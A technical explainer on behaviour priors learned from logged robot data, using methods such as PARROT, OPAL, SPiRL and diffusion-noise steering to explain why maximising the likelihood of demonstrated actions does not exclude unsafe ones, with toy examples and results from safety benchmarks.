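# Behaviour priors learned from offline data: why maximising the likelihood of demonstrated actions does not by itself exclude unsafe ones

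## What a behaviour prior is and what it means to exclude an action

A behaviour prior is a probability distribution over actions, given the current state, that a model learns from logged data and that researchers then reuse on new tasks. Behaviour priors are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. This is slow because an agent that starts from nothing tries many useless movements before one happens to earn a reward, and with a physical robot, some of those movements do damage. A prior makes the agent's early attempts more likely to use movements that worked before.

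*PARROT* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trains such a prior on successful trials from many robot manipulation tasks and lets a new agent act through it. *Keep Doing What Worked* (2020) instead uses the prior as a reference and constrains the new policy to stay close to it. Some much larger systems, called vision-language-action models (VLAs), also learn from recorded robot behaviour. A VLA is a robot policy that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a model trained on both robot trajectories and web data.

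### A robot, a box and a wall

In *SAFER*, Slack, Chow and colleagues (2022) built forty simulated tasks, inspired by the game Operation, in which a robot arm has to lift an object out of an open box without touching the box. In a simplified version of one task, the gripper already holds the object, and the only decision is which of three ways the arm leaves the box.

| Lift | Safe? | In the demonstrations? |
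|---|---|---|
| Straight up | Yes | Yes |
| At a slant, clear of the wall | Yes | No |
| Pressing against the wall | No | No |

The log contains no slanted lifts and no presses against the wall, so counting records cannot distinguish between the two. Those last two rows show most of the difficulty with behaviour priors and safety.

The *state* $s$ is the situation in which the agent acts. In Slack and colleagues' tasks, it is a 48 by 48 pixel camera image. The *action* $a$ is what the agent does in that state, normally a small motor command, although it is convenient to treat a whole lift as one action. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives each action a probability in each state, and the agent draws its next action from those probabilities. Running a policy from the start of an attempt to its end produces a *rollout*, the recorded sequence $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$. A behaviour prior is a policy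 whose purpose is to help other policies learn.

The *reward* $r(s,a)$ measures progress on the task. In the SAFER tasks, it is 1 when the object comes out of the box and −1 for every time step before that. The *violation function* $\omega(s,a) \in \{0,1\}$ is 1 when the arm touches the box and 0 otherwise. An *unsafe action* is one with $\omega = 1$ in the given state, so whether an action is unsafe can depend on the state. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a household robot can safely drop a sponge but not a cast-iron pot while cooking.

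That reward does not depend on the wall. A lift that scrapes along the wall and frees the object one step sooner earns more reward than a clean lift, so a rollout can be both successful and unsafe. Slack and colleagues also assume that $\omega$ labels exist for the logged data but not for the new task. The *downstream learner*, the reinforcement learning agent that uses the prior to learn the new task, receives only a reward for success, so the prior has to steer it away from the wall if it is to avoid the wall from the outset.

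### Making recorded actions likely

The simplest way to learn a policy from a log is behaviour cloning, which treats the recorded actions as correct answers and fits a model to them. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, starts from a plain question: how probable are the demonstrations if the learner follows this policy? With $N$ recorded pairs, treated as independent, the answer is the product of the probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$. Products of many small numbers are awkward to compute with, so training maximises the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

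$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i)$$

This is the *log-likelihood*. If the log holds 100 lifts, all straight up, a policy that gives the straight lift probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of 100 × ln 0.5, or about −69. Raising the probability to 0.8 increases the score to about −22, and raising it to 1 gives the maximum score of 0. The sum includes only recorded actions, so pressing against the wall has no term of its own. It affects the score only because probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to pressing leaves less for the other lifts.

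Motor commands are usually continuous, so the model assigns them a probability density (probability per unit of angle or distance) instead of a probability. A common choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose centre the model computes from the state. If the width is fixed, maximising the log-likelihood is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between the centre and the recorded action, which is the loss Santana gives for continuous actions.

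Singh and colleagues train their prior by maximising this same quantity, but with a more flexible distribution than a single Gaussian. Their method differs from ordinary cloning mainly in its data, which come from many earlier tasks, and in what happens after training.

### KL divergence depends on the order

Log-likelihood has a close relative that recurs throughout the literature on priors. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly one distribution $Q$ stands in for another, $P$:

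$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ can change the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

Take just two outcomes, a clean lift and a lift that touches the wall. A slightly careless operator $P$ touches the wall once in a hundred lifts, so the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. A model $Q$ of that operator has them at 0.8 and 0.2. Then

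$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = 0.99 \ln \tfrac{0.99}{0.8} + 0.01 \ln \tfrac{0.01}{0.2} \approx 0.18$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = 0.8 \ln \tfrac{0.8}{0.99} + 0.2 \ln \tfrac{0.2}{0.01} \approx 0.43$$

If we replace the careless operator with one who never touches the wall, the divergence with the operator's distribution first barely changes. It is ln(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. With the model's distribution first, the divergence becomes infinite, because the model gives a fifth of its probability to touching the wall, which the operator never does.

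Behaviour cloning minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{expert}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the order of the divergence that does not directly penalise probability on actions the expert never takes. This divergence equals the average of $\ln \pi_{\text{expert}}$ minus the average of $\ln \pi$, both taken over the expert's actions. Training cannot change the first average, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the expected log-likelihood. *Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (Osa and Ota, 2026) states this equivalence as the standard formulation of cloning.

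*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers around an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner with a fixed-width Gaussian policy minimises the cloning objective by centring itself between the two routes, and so drives into the obstacle. The objective imposes an infinite penalty for giving either route zero probability, but "no explicit penalty for generating outlier samples". Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence makes the learner settle on one side. The crash depends on the fixed-width Gaussian, because a policy able to represent two separate peaks could match the driver without also steering into the obstacle.

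### Three meanings of "exclude"

Whether a prior excludes an unsafe action depends on what "exclude" means, and the literature supports at least three readings. A continuous version of the box example shows how they differ. The action is the sideways drift of the lift in centimetres, with a wall 3 cm away on either side. A drift of 2 cm is a safe slanted lift, while a drift of 3 cm or more in either direction presses against the wall. Every demonstration goes straight up, so its drift is 0. The prior is a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation of 1 cm, and fitting it by maximum likelihood gives a mean of 0. The fitted prior assigns a probability of about 0.27% to pressing against the wall.

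In the strictest sense, a distribution excludes an action if the action lies outside its *support*, the set of actions to which it gives non-zero probability. Any single exact drift has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so for drifts the test has to apply to the whole unsafe region. The Gaussian fails this test because its density is positive at every drift. Discrete policies usually fail too. They normally end in a softmax, which exponentiates a score for each action and divides by the total, and an exponential is never zero. With a score of 10 for the straight lift and 0 for each of the others, pressing still has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. More training can reduce that probability, but it stays above zero as long as the scores are finite. Making it exactly zero requires a design choice, such as a rule that removes the action or clips the range of drifts.

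Safe reinforcement learning has a counterpart for whole rollouts. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a formulation in which the accumulated safety cost must stay within its limit with probability 1. Definitions of support are often less strict, however. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the support of the data in a state using a small threshold on how often an action occurs there, which is a step towards the next reading.

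One way to define excluding unsafe actions is to require that their probability stay below a stated threshold. Slack and colleagues write this constraint as $\mathbb{E}[\omega(s,a)] \leq \epsilon$ in each state, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerable level of violation. Because $\omega$ is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise, the expectation is the probability of an unsafe action. The Gaussian prior meets a threshold of 1% but not 0.1%, so calling the probability "low" isn't enough to show that the prior excludes unsafe actions. The thresholds used can also be high, as in Slack and colleagues' main experiments, where they chose a bound that allowed up to 15% unsafe actions.

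The threshold also needs a unit. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) separates constraints that must hold at every time step from constraints on a cost that accumulates over time. A 0.27% chance of contact with the wall per action becomes a 24% chance of at least one contact over 100 independent actions. A threshold on density also depends on the unit of length. The Gaussian's density at the wall is 0.0044 per centimetre, or 0.00044 per millimetre, so the same prior can be above or below a fixed numerical limit depending on the unit. The physically relevant quantity is the probability of the whole unsafe region, which depends on the region's width as well as the density inside it.

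**Out of reach of a later learner.** The first two readings concern sampling from the prior, but a downstream learner does not have to sample. In Singh and colleagues' design, it chooses a *latent action*, a code $z$ that the prior converts into a real action. In the box example, the conversion could be as simple as "drift equals $z$ centimetres". Codes drawn at random from a standard Gaussian would then hit the wall 0.27% of the time, but a learner that has found some advantage in pressing against the wall can choose $z = 4$ and hit it every time.

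Singh and colleagues wanted this freedom. Their conversion is invertible, so every real action has a code that produces it, and the new agent "retains full control" and can try behaviour absent from the data. This clearly helps when a new task calls for a slanted lift, but it also means that such a prior can satisfy a demanding threshold and still leave the unsafe action entirely available. Excluding an action requires a further restriction, such as the limit on $z$ that Slack and colleagues add in SAFER. In the toy box, keeping $z$ strictly between −3 and 3 rules out pressing and keeps every safe slant. A limit of 1 would also be safe but would lose most of the slanted lifts.

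Assigning an action zero probability under the prior excludes it only if the learner acts exclusively through that prior and the prior stays unchanged. If later training adjusts the prior's parameters, or mixes its actions with those of another policy, the action may no longer have zero probability.

### The claim under examination

Slack and colleagues argue that maximising the likelihood of demonstrated actions does not by itself exclude unsafe ones. Their argument concerns skill discovery, the family of methods that extract reusable actions from logged data. These methods, they argue, only raise the likelihood of useful actions. Training on unsafe rollouts would raise the likelihood of failures, so it is sensible to leave them out of the data. Unsafe actions may then be *out-of-distribution*, unlike anything the model has trained on. Generative models are known to handle such inputs badly,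 sometimes rating them as more likely than familiar ones. A prior whose training data contained no contact with the wall could therefore steer a downstream learner that relies on high-likelihood actions towards it.

That argument contains two claims. The weaker claim is that a high likelihood on the recorded actions does not guarantee that the prior excludes unsafe ones. This can be true even of a prior that is harmless in practice, like the softmax with its one chance in 22,000. The stronger claim is that priors trained on safe data may, as Slack and colleagues put it, "counter-intuitively, encourage unsafe behavior". Whether they do depends on the model and the data, so only measurements on trained priors can support this claim.

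The weaker claim is close to trivial if "exclude" means giving an action zero probability, since a softmax or an unbounded Gaussian gives every action some probability whatever the objective. The claim is more informative if "exclude" means keeping an action's probability below a threshold. A prior that puts 0.8 on the straight lift could put the remaining 0.2 on either the slant or the press, and the log-likelihood of the demonstrations would be the same.

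## How skill discovery turns logged actions into a new action space

In skill discovery, the downstream learner chooses codes instead of motor commands. The learned map from codes to movements therefore determines which movements the learner can produce and which it tends to produce before it receives any reward. Two methods from 2020, OPAL and PARROT, take opposite approaches to which movements the learner can produce.

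### OPAL: ten steps of behaviour in one code

*OPAL* (Ajay, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from logs that serve no particular task. In its maze experiments, the log records a simulated ant robot wandering, and the new task is to cross the maze from one corner to the opposite one. The log need not contain that route, but it contains plenty of walking and turning. OPAL cuts the log into windows of $c = 10$ steps, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, \dots, s_9, a_9)$, and learns a code for each window without using rewards.

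It trains three neural networks together. The encoder $q_\phi(z \mid \tau)$ takes in the whole window and outputs a Gaussian over codes, each of which is a vector of eight numbers. The decoder $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, z)$ takes a code and the current state and outputs a Gaussian over the next action. If the code stays fixed for ten steps, the decoder behaves like one short skill, which Ajay and colleagues call a primitive. The prior $\rho_\omega(z \mid s_0)$ takes only the first state and predicts which codes the encoder would give to windows that start there. Training minimises

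$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D},\, z \sim q_\phi(z \mid \tau)} \left[ -\sum_{t=0}^{c-1} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, z) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, \rho_\omega(z \mid s_0)\big) \right] \leq \epsilon_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The first expression is the reconstruction loss. The encoder turns a window into a code, and the loss is low if the decoder, given that code, assigns high probability to the recorded actions. This is the cloning objective with its sign reversed and a code added to the input, so it still has separate terms only for recorded actions.

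The constraint requires each window's code to be roughly predictable from the window's first state, so the encoder cannot assign codes arbitrarily. This makes a code more likely to be meaningful in a state the log does not contain. Ajay and colleagues implement the constraint as a penalty with weight $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the method is a conditional variational autoencoder (VAE), a standard generative model that maximises a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. They avoid presenting it as a VAE because maximising likelihood alone can produce useless codes. If a single policy generated the whole log, a decoder could fit it perfectly while ignoring $z$, and every code would then produce the same behaviour. A weaker penalty encourages distinct codes for distinct behaviours.

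As in cloning, the order of the KL divergence does not directly penalise a prior for covering codes the encoder never uses. Suppose that, from one state, the encoder puts left turns near $z = -2$ and right turns near $z = 2$. A single Gaussian fitted to both peaks at 0, a code that no recorded window produced. The decoder still outputs an action for that code, but the reconstruction loss was never computed for it.

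Next, the encoder relabels a log that does have rewards. Each ten-step window becomes one long transition,

$$\left(s_0,\; z,\; \sum_{t=0}^{c-1} \gamma^t r_t,\; s_c\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A route of 1,000 motor commands becomes a sequence of 100 codes. On these transitions, Ajay and colleagues train a high-level policy $\pi_\psi(z \mid s)$ with conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm that discourages actions unlike those in the data. They also give the decoder some further cloning on the relabelled windows, so that its behaviour continues to match the codes.

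### What OPAL's codes can and cannot keep out

Ajay and colleagues say that the primitives "delineate the behaviors that are supported by the data" from the rest. "Supported" is looser here than in its strict sense, because the decoder outputs a Gaussian, which gives every action a nonzero probability density. A better reading is that the learner can target only actions resembling logged ones, although random sampling may produce others.

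The OPAL paper proves that if a policy is close, on average, to the policies that generated the data, then some distribution over codes approximately reproduces it, with an error bound that shrinks as the reconstruction loss falls. This holds for careless policies as well as careful ones. If most operators in a log habitually scraped the wall of the box, OPAL's codes would include scraping. The theorem does not cover what the decoder does with a code unlike any it has trained on.

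The gains in task performance were large. Ajay and colleagues compared CQL on the raw log with CQL on OPAL's codes in two mazes and a simulated kitchen where a robot arm moves a kettle, a microwave door and other objects. The scores are percentage success rates averaged over four training runs.

| Task | CQL | CQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.7 | 81.1 |
| Large maze | 14.9 | 70.3 |
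| Kitchen, mixed data | 52.4 | 69.3 |
| Kitchen, partly task-directed data | 50.1 | 80.2 |

One competing algorithm, EMaQ, matched OPAL on the mixed kitchen data with 70.8%. OPAL also helped when the learner had only ten demonstrations of the new task and no reward, increasing cloning's success rate on the medium maze from 30.1% to 81.5%. Primitives learned from expert pick-and-place data also transferred to different tasks, raising a standard reinforcement learning algorithm from 15.2% to 70.1% on a set of ten manipulation tasks. But in the large maze with a reward only at the goal, an agent learning online scored zero even with OPAL's primitives.

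It is less clear that restricting the learner to supported behaviour caused these gains. When Ajay and colleagues set the window length to a single step, which removes the benefit of planning in longer chunks but keeps the learned codes, performance fell to about that of plain CQL. They conclude that the longer chunks are one of the main reasons OPAL works. CQL already discourages unfamiliar actions, so a second restriction may have added little. The scores also measure only success at the task, not how often the robot did something harmful on the way.

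### PARROT: an invertible map from noise to actions

In PARROT, a code stands for a single action, and the learner picks a new code at every time step. Singh and colleagues generated the data with randomised scripts that drove a simulated arm, and kept only the attempts that ended in a successful grasp or rearrangement. The dataset covers more than 50 everyday objects and contains 50,000 trajectories of 25 steps each, or 1.25 million camera images, each paired with a seven-number motor command.

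The prior is a conditional normalising flow, $a = f_\phi(z; s)$. A normalising flow is an invertible function, built from neural networks, that turns samples from a simple distribution into samples from a complicated one. Here the simple distribution $p_z$ is a standard Gaussian over seven numbers. The flow is conditional because it depends on the image, so the same code $z$ produces different movements in different scenes.

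Neural networks are not usually invertible, so the flow needs a special structure. Singh and colleagues use real NVP, which is built from *affine coupling layers*. Each layer leaves some of its input numbers unchanged and feeds them, together with the image, to a network that computes a scale and a shift for the remaining numbers. Inverting the layer means computing the same scale and shift from the unchanged numbers, then subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale. The network can be as complicated as necessary because inverting the layer does not require inverting the network. PARROT stacks four such layers.

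Invertibility also gives the exact density of any action, through the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_{\text{prior}}(a \mid s) = p_z\big(f_\phi^{-1}(a; s)\big) \left| \det \frac{\partial f_\phi^{-1}(a; s)}{\partial a} \right|$$

The first factor is the Gaussian density of the code that produces $a$. The second corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the codes. If the map squeezes a wide range of codes into a narrow range of actions, the density of those actions is correspondingly higher.

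As a one-dimensional example, suppose the demonstrated lifts out of the box vary around the vertical with a standard deviation of half a centimetre. A simple flow fitted to them is $a = 0.5z$, where $a$ is the sideways drift in centimetres and $z$ is the code. Its inverse is $z = 2a$, so the correction factor is 2. At zero drift the density is 0.40 × 2, or about 0.8 per centimetre. The wall, 3 cm away, corresponds to a code of 6 or −6, and a draw from a standard Gaussian is at least that extreme about twice in a billion times.

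Training maximises the log-likelihood of the recorded actions. The Gaussian factor pulls the codes of these actions towards zero, and the determinant stops the map from sending every action to zero, because its logarithm would then fall without limit. Unrecorded actions get whatever codes the resulting map assigns them. In the toy flow, pressing the wall goes from improbable to extremely improbable as the demonstrations become tidier, but it always has a code.

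The downstream learner then trains a policy $\pi(z \mid s)$ with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Singh and colleagues start this policy at the same standard Gaussian, so its first attempts are samples from the prior, and a robot facing objects reaches for them straight away. Training then shifts the policy towards codes that earn more reward, while the flow stays fixed.

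Singh and colleagues tested PARROT on tasks such as putting a can in a pan, with objects absent from the training data and a reward only on completion. In learning curves averaged over three training runs, SAC from scratch made no progress on any task, and SAC initialised by cloning made progress on only two. PARROT solved all the tasks, although it needed thousands of trials to reach high success rates. It performed similarly with 10,000 trajectories and with 50,000.

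### Reachable in principle, learnable in practice

The closest comparison in the PARROT experiments replaces the flow with a conditional VAE and has the learner choose among the VAE's codes. This version began about as well as PARROT but levelled off much earlier. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to invertibility, which a VAE's decoder does not guarantee. The two models differ in other ways too, but their similar starting points suggest that the flow helped the learner keep improving rather than giving it a much better initial guess.

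A decoder like OPAL's can be unable to produce some action sequences because its code has too few numbers. For example, ten steps of a seven-number motor command make seventy numbers, and a smooth map from an eight-number code to those seventy can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences. An invertible map, by contrast, needs as many inputs as outputs. Compression also helps make OPAL's codes easy to search, so the restriction is useful up to a point.

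*Flow to Control* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tries to measure how much the restriction lowers the return. It splits the gap between a hierarchical policy and the best possible one into three parts. The first comes from fitting the low-level skills to limited data, the second comes from learning the high-level policy offline, and the third, *representation error*, is the return lost because no choice of codes reproduces the best policy. The paper's method, Lossless Primitive Discovery (LPD), removes representation error by using an invertible flow from a code to a whole sequence of actions. It combines OPAL's longer chunks with an invertible map like PARROT's.

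To isolate representation error, Yang and colleagues set the window to a single step on one of the medium mazes. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline algorithm, performed far worse with OPAL's codes than when it chose motor commands directly, but about as well with LPD's codes. They also plotted how far each agent's actions lay from logged actions in similar states. OPAL's actions stayed close to the logged ones, while LPD's ranged more widely. Ajay and colleagues' own one-step test of OPAL showed no loss relative to CQL, so how much a restrictive decoder hurts performance may depend on the algorithm that uses it.

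With longer windows, LPD had the higher average in 13 of 15 comparisons, each over five training runs. These rows show the range of the results:

| Task | IQL with LPD | IQL with OPAL |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete demonstrations | 75.0 | 11.5 |
| Medium maze, diverse data | 83.7 | 42.8 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Kitchen, partly task-directed data | 72.5 | 74.9 |

The last row is slightly uncertain because another table in the same paper gives LPD 74.9 on that task, which would make it a tie. Yang and colleagues also ran OPAL themselves, using its developers' code and tuning its settings. The results are decent evidence that a lossy decoder can discard useful actions, sometimes disastrously, and that on some tasks it discards nothing important.

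Both designs select actions by a property other than safety. In the box example, a decoder that never drifts more than 1.5 cm excludes the safe slant along with the unsafe press, as does too tight a limit on $z$. The flow $a = 0.5z$ can produce both actions. Neither map was trained on violation labels, so either one could keep the slant and exclude the press only by chance.

A learner may fail to find an action even when the action has a code. Singh and colleagues trained one prior only on grasping and then tested it on pick-and-place tasks, which require the robot to open its gripper, a movement the training data never showed. Every opening action still had a code, yet success stayed close to zero. A prior trained on pick-and-place handled grasping well. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the probability of an action absent from the data can become very low. An unsafe action may be equally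 hard to find, but this protection is accidental and depends on whether the rewards on a new task lead the learner towards the action.

### SPiRL: a skill needs the right state

The third early design neither removes codes nor leaves the choice among them entirely free. Pertsch, Lee and Lim (2020), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors*, encode short action sequences much as OPAL does and learn a *skill prior* $p_a(z \mid s)$, which predicts the codes that fit the current state. The downstream learner then maximises

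$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \tilde{r}(s_t, z_t) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z_t \mid s_t) \,\|\, p_a(z_t \mid s_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\tilde{r}$ is the reward collected while one skill runs and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. The learner can use any code, but straying far from the predicted ones costs it some of the objective. SPiRL, as they call the method, was the only one of those they compared that reached the goal in a large unfamiliar maze.

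In Pertsch and colleagues' test without the skill prior, an agent that picked skills at random from the same learned space often collided with walls, even though the data consisted of trajectories that reached their goals. SPiRL's decoder turns a code into a fixed sequence of actions regardless of the state, so a left turn that was sensible in one corridor can hit a wall in another. A space built entirely from successful skills can therefore still contain many unsafe actions. Pertsch and colleagues suggest that priors from human demonstrations could steer exploration away from danger in areas such as autonomous driving, but leave that to future work.

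### Steering the noise of current robot policies

Many recent robot policies already contain a code of this kind. A diffusion policy turns a vector of random noise $w$ into an action by removing the noise over several steps, and training on demonstrations makes Gaussian noise yield actions distributed like the demonstrator's. Flow matching also starts from noise. With a deterministic sampler, the policy is a fixed function that maps a state and a noise vector to an action, as $f_\phi$ does in PARROT.

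Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning*, train a small policy by reinforcement learning to choose $w$ instead of drawing it at random, and leave the large model unchanged. They call this DSRL. On a real robot arm, a policy cloned from ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 episodes of steering, it succeeded in 9 of 10. With $\pi_0$, a VLA with 3.3 billion parameters, steering raised success at turning on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20. *Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) uses DSRL as the base algorithm for finetuning generalist robot policies that respond with a delay.

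Unlike PARROT, a diffusion policy is not guaranteed to be invertible. Many noise vectors can lead to the same action, as Wagenmaker and colleagues point out, especially if the demonstrator's actions varied little. A policy trained on very narrow data might leave the learner too few options to improve. Wagenmaker and colleagues preferred diffusion partly because normalising flows had done poorly in robotics, but newer work uses flows again. *NinA* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2025) replaced a VLA's diffusion decoder with a flow so that it could produce an action in one pass, and *NF-VLA* (2026) trains a vision-language model and a flow together by exact maximum likelihood. Invertible policies are therefore available again, now in much larger models.

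Researchers disagree about how far noise steering keeps a robot within familiar behaviour. Wagenmaker and colleagues argue that a diffusion policy outputs only in-distribution actions by construction, so the learner can choose any noise. But the policy sees only ordinary Gaussian noise in training. In *LoRN*, Liu, Anwar and colleagues (2026) scaled the noise up and down and measured how often four frozen policies still completed their tasks. One of them, Cosmos3-Edge, failed when the noise was more than about 5% larger or smaller than normal. DreamZero-14B tolerated noise from 0.1 to 1.2 times the normal size. These results cast some doubt on the idea that every noise vector leads to demonstrator-like behaviour, although a failed task does not show which actions the robot took.

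Liu and colleagues respond by keeping the steered noise close to its usual size and letting the learner control only a few directions in it. They work mainly with world-action models, which predict future video as well as actions. They found that steering the video noise changed the robot's actions more than steering the action noise. Across ten pairings of model and task, their method raised the success rate by an average of 26.2 percentage points, compared with 7.1 points for DSRL applied to the action noise. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) has a similar aim and keeps codes near the region where the original noise is dense.

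A learner's codes can also be kept within a hard boundary, as in *ReFORM* (2026). Zhang, So and colleagues object that PARROT's learner can output codes of any size and so leave the data's distribution. This matters most in offline learning, where the agent cannot try an action and find out that it was a mistake. DSRL limits the size of its codes, but Zhang and colleagues found its performance sensitive to the chosen limit. In ReFORM, the cloned policy starts from noise spread evenly inside a ball, and a second flow chooses noise that cannot leave that ball, so the final actions stay within what the cloned policy can produce. That range approximates the support of the data. Across 40 simulated tasks, ReFORM with one fixed group of settings outperformed competitors whose settings were tuned individually.

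Limiting a policy to actions covered by the data is not the same as limiting it to safe actions. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) calls the support of the dataset the "safe manifold", but in the box task the safe slant lies outside the demonstrations. Researchers also sometimes want a broader prior. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves that standard cloning can fail to cover actions the demonstrator would take, which hampers later reinforcement learning, and proposes a policy that also reflects uncertainty about the demonstrator. This policy gives more probability to actions that a limited set of demonstrations leaves in doubt, which in the box task could include both the slant and the press.

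## Which rollouts are kept, and why failed and unsafe ones are dropped

Before training, researchers choose which rollouts the prior will learn from. Most keep the successes and drop the failures. This makes sense with a likelihood objective, which would train the prior to imitate the failed rollouts too.

Suppose a log of 100 lifts out of the box contains 80 straight lifts and 20 presses against the wall. A model flexible enough to match any frequencies gets its highest log-likelihood by giving the straight lift 0.8 and the press 0.2, so it reproduces the mistake as often as the operator made it. Each record pushes up the probability of its own action, and only competition from the other records holds that probability down. A researcher who knows which lifts were bad can give each record a weight $w_i$ and maximise

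$$\sum_i w_i \ln \pi(a_i \mid s_i), \qquad w_i \geq 0.$$

If each press has a weight of 0.5, the probability of pressing falls to 10/90, or about 11%. A weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the presses from the log, and no non-negative weight has a stronger effect. Training the model against pressing requires a negative weight or some other penalty, which amounts to a different objective.

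### Filters and weights

In PARROT, Singh and colleagues keep only successful rollouts, regardless of what the arm touched on the way. This is equivalent to giving each whole rollout a weight of 1 or 0. The stored data have no reward labels, so this filter is the only point at which the outcome of an attempt affects the prior.

OPAL's skill-learning stage gives every window a weight of 1. With no target task in its logs, there is no success to filter by.

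VLA training is closer to PARROT. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training set as high-quality human demonstrations. When a dataset also contains failures, developers often remove them. *Cloak* (2026), a method for moving a policy to new grippers, follows the open-source openpi training recipe and drops every episode labelled as a failure from DROID, a large collection of real-robot recordings. This removes about 22% of 95,000 episodes. *DreamVLA* (2026) accepts an episode from a simulated humanoid robot only if it passes a success test for its task. It warns that difficult scenes may contribute fewer accepted episodes and that successes may contain little corrective behaviour.

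*Keep Doing What Worked* proposes a softer kind of selection, the *advantage-weighted behaviour model*. It weights individual steps by how well things went afterwards, and trains the prior to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t} \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; f\big(R(\tau_{t:N}) - \hat{V}(s_t)\big)\right], \qquad R(\tau_{t:N}) = \sum_{j=t}^{N-1} \gamma^{j-t} r(s_j, a_j) + \gamma^{N-t}\, \hat{V}(s_N).$$

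$\hat{V}(s)$ estimates how much reward the current policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. $R$ is the reward the recorded snippet collected after step $t$, plus the estimated value of the state in which it ended. $R$ minus $\hat{V}(s)$ is the *advantage* of the recorded behaviour over the current policy. The function $f$ turns the advantage into a weight, and the paper uses a step function that is 1 when the advantage is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Early on, the current policy is poor and nearly everything in the log does better, so the prior is trained on most of the data. As the policy improves, more snippets do worse than it and are dropped.

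This is useful when a log mixes several tasks, because a snippet that is worthless for one task can be valuable for another. It requires a reward function for the new task that researchers can evaluate on old data, but the log doesn't need outcome labels. According to the paper, consistent but irrelevant behaviour is more damaging than random behaviour, because a learner will pick up a consistent pattern but not noise.

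However, $f$ is never negative, so the lowest weight it can give a bad action is zero. The advantage also depends only on reward. In Slack and colleagues' box tasks, the reward is −1 per step until success and 1 for success. Suppose a clean lift takes six steps, for a total of −4, while a lift that scrapes along the wall takes five, for a total of −3. A policy that does each half the time has an estimated value of −3.5 (ignoring discounting), so the scrape gets a weight of 1 and the clean lift a weight of 0.

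### What happened when PARROT got the unsafe steps back

In an appendix to the SAFER paper, Slack and colleagues tested whether dropping unsafe data helps. They had labelled every step of a million-step log for whether it violated safety and whether it belonged to a successful rollout. In their main experiments, they trained PARROT only on safe steps from successful rollouts. For the appendix, they kept the success filter but put the unsafe steps back. Success rates fell, and the downstream learner committed more violations per step during training.

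They conclude that PARROT does best with safe, successful data only. The comparison is shown as learning curves without summary figures, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The comparison also leaves out unsafe steps from failed rollouts, which might have done more harm.

Training only on safe data still left PARROT far from safe. In the main experiments, it averaged between 13 and 6,332 violations per 50,000 training steps, depending on the task. Under this objective, both options are poor, but discarding unsafe data looks better than keeping it.

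### Successful rollouts can be unsafe

Slack and colleagues could remove the unsafe steps because they had a violation label for each one. Most developers have only a success label, which is a weak substitute.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added safety checks to two existing simulated benchmarks, LIBERO for tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365 for kitchen tasks. It left the tasks and success tests unchanged and recorded forces, tilts and movements while 24 policies ran. A rollout counts as unsafe if it breaks any of up to eight kinds of rule, such as contact above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object more than 5 mm, or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. Rules that conflict with a task don't apply to it, so a robot may tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

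Each of the fifteen tabletop policies with success rates above 90% broke a rule in 18–28% of its episodes. In the kitchens, 38–56% of each policy's successful rollouts were unsafe. The policy with the highest kitchen success rate, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 at 81.9%, ranked sixth of nine for safety.

Success is some evidence of safety. Across 18,000 episodes, 22% of successes broke a rule, compared with 58% of failures. But there were about five times as many successes as failures, so keeping only the successes would remove roughly 1,700 unsafe episodes and leave 3,324, about two thirds of the unsafe total.

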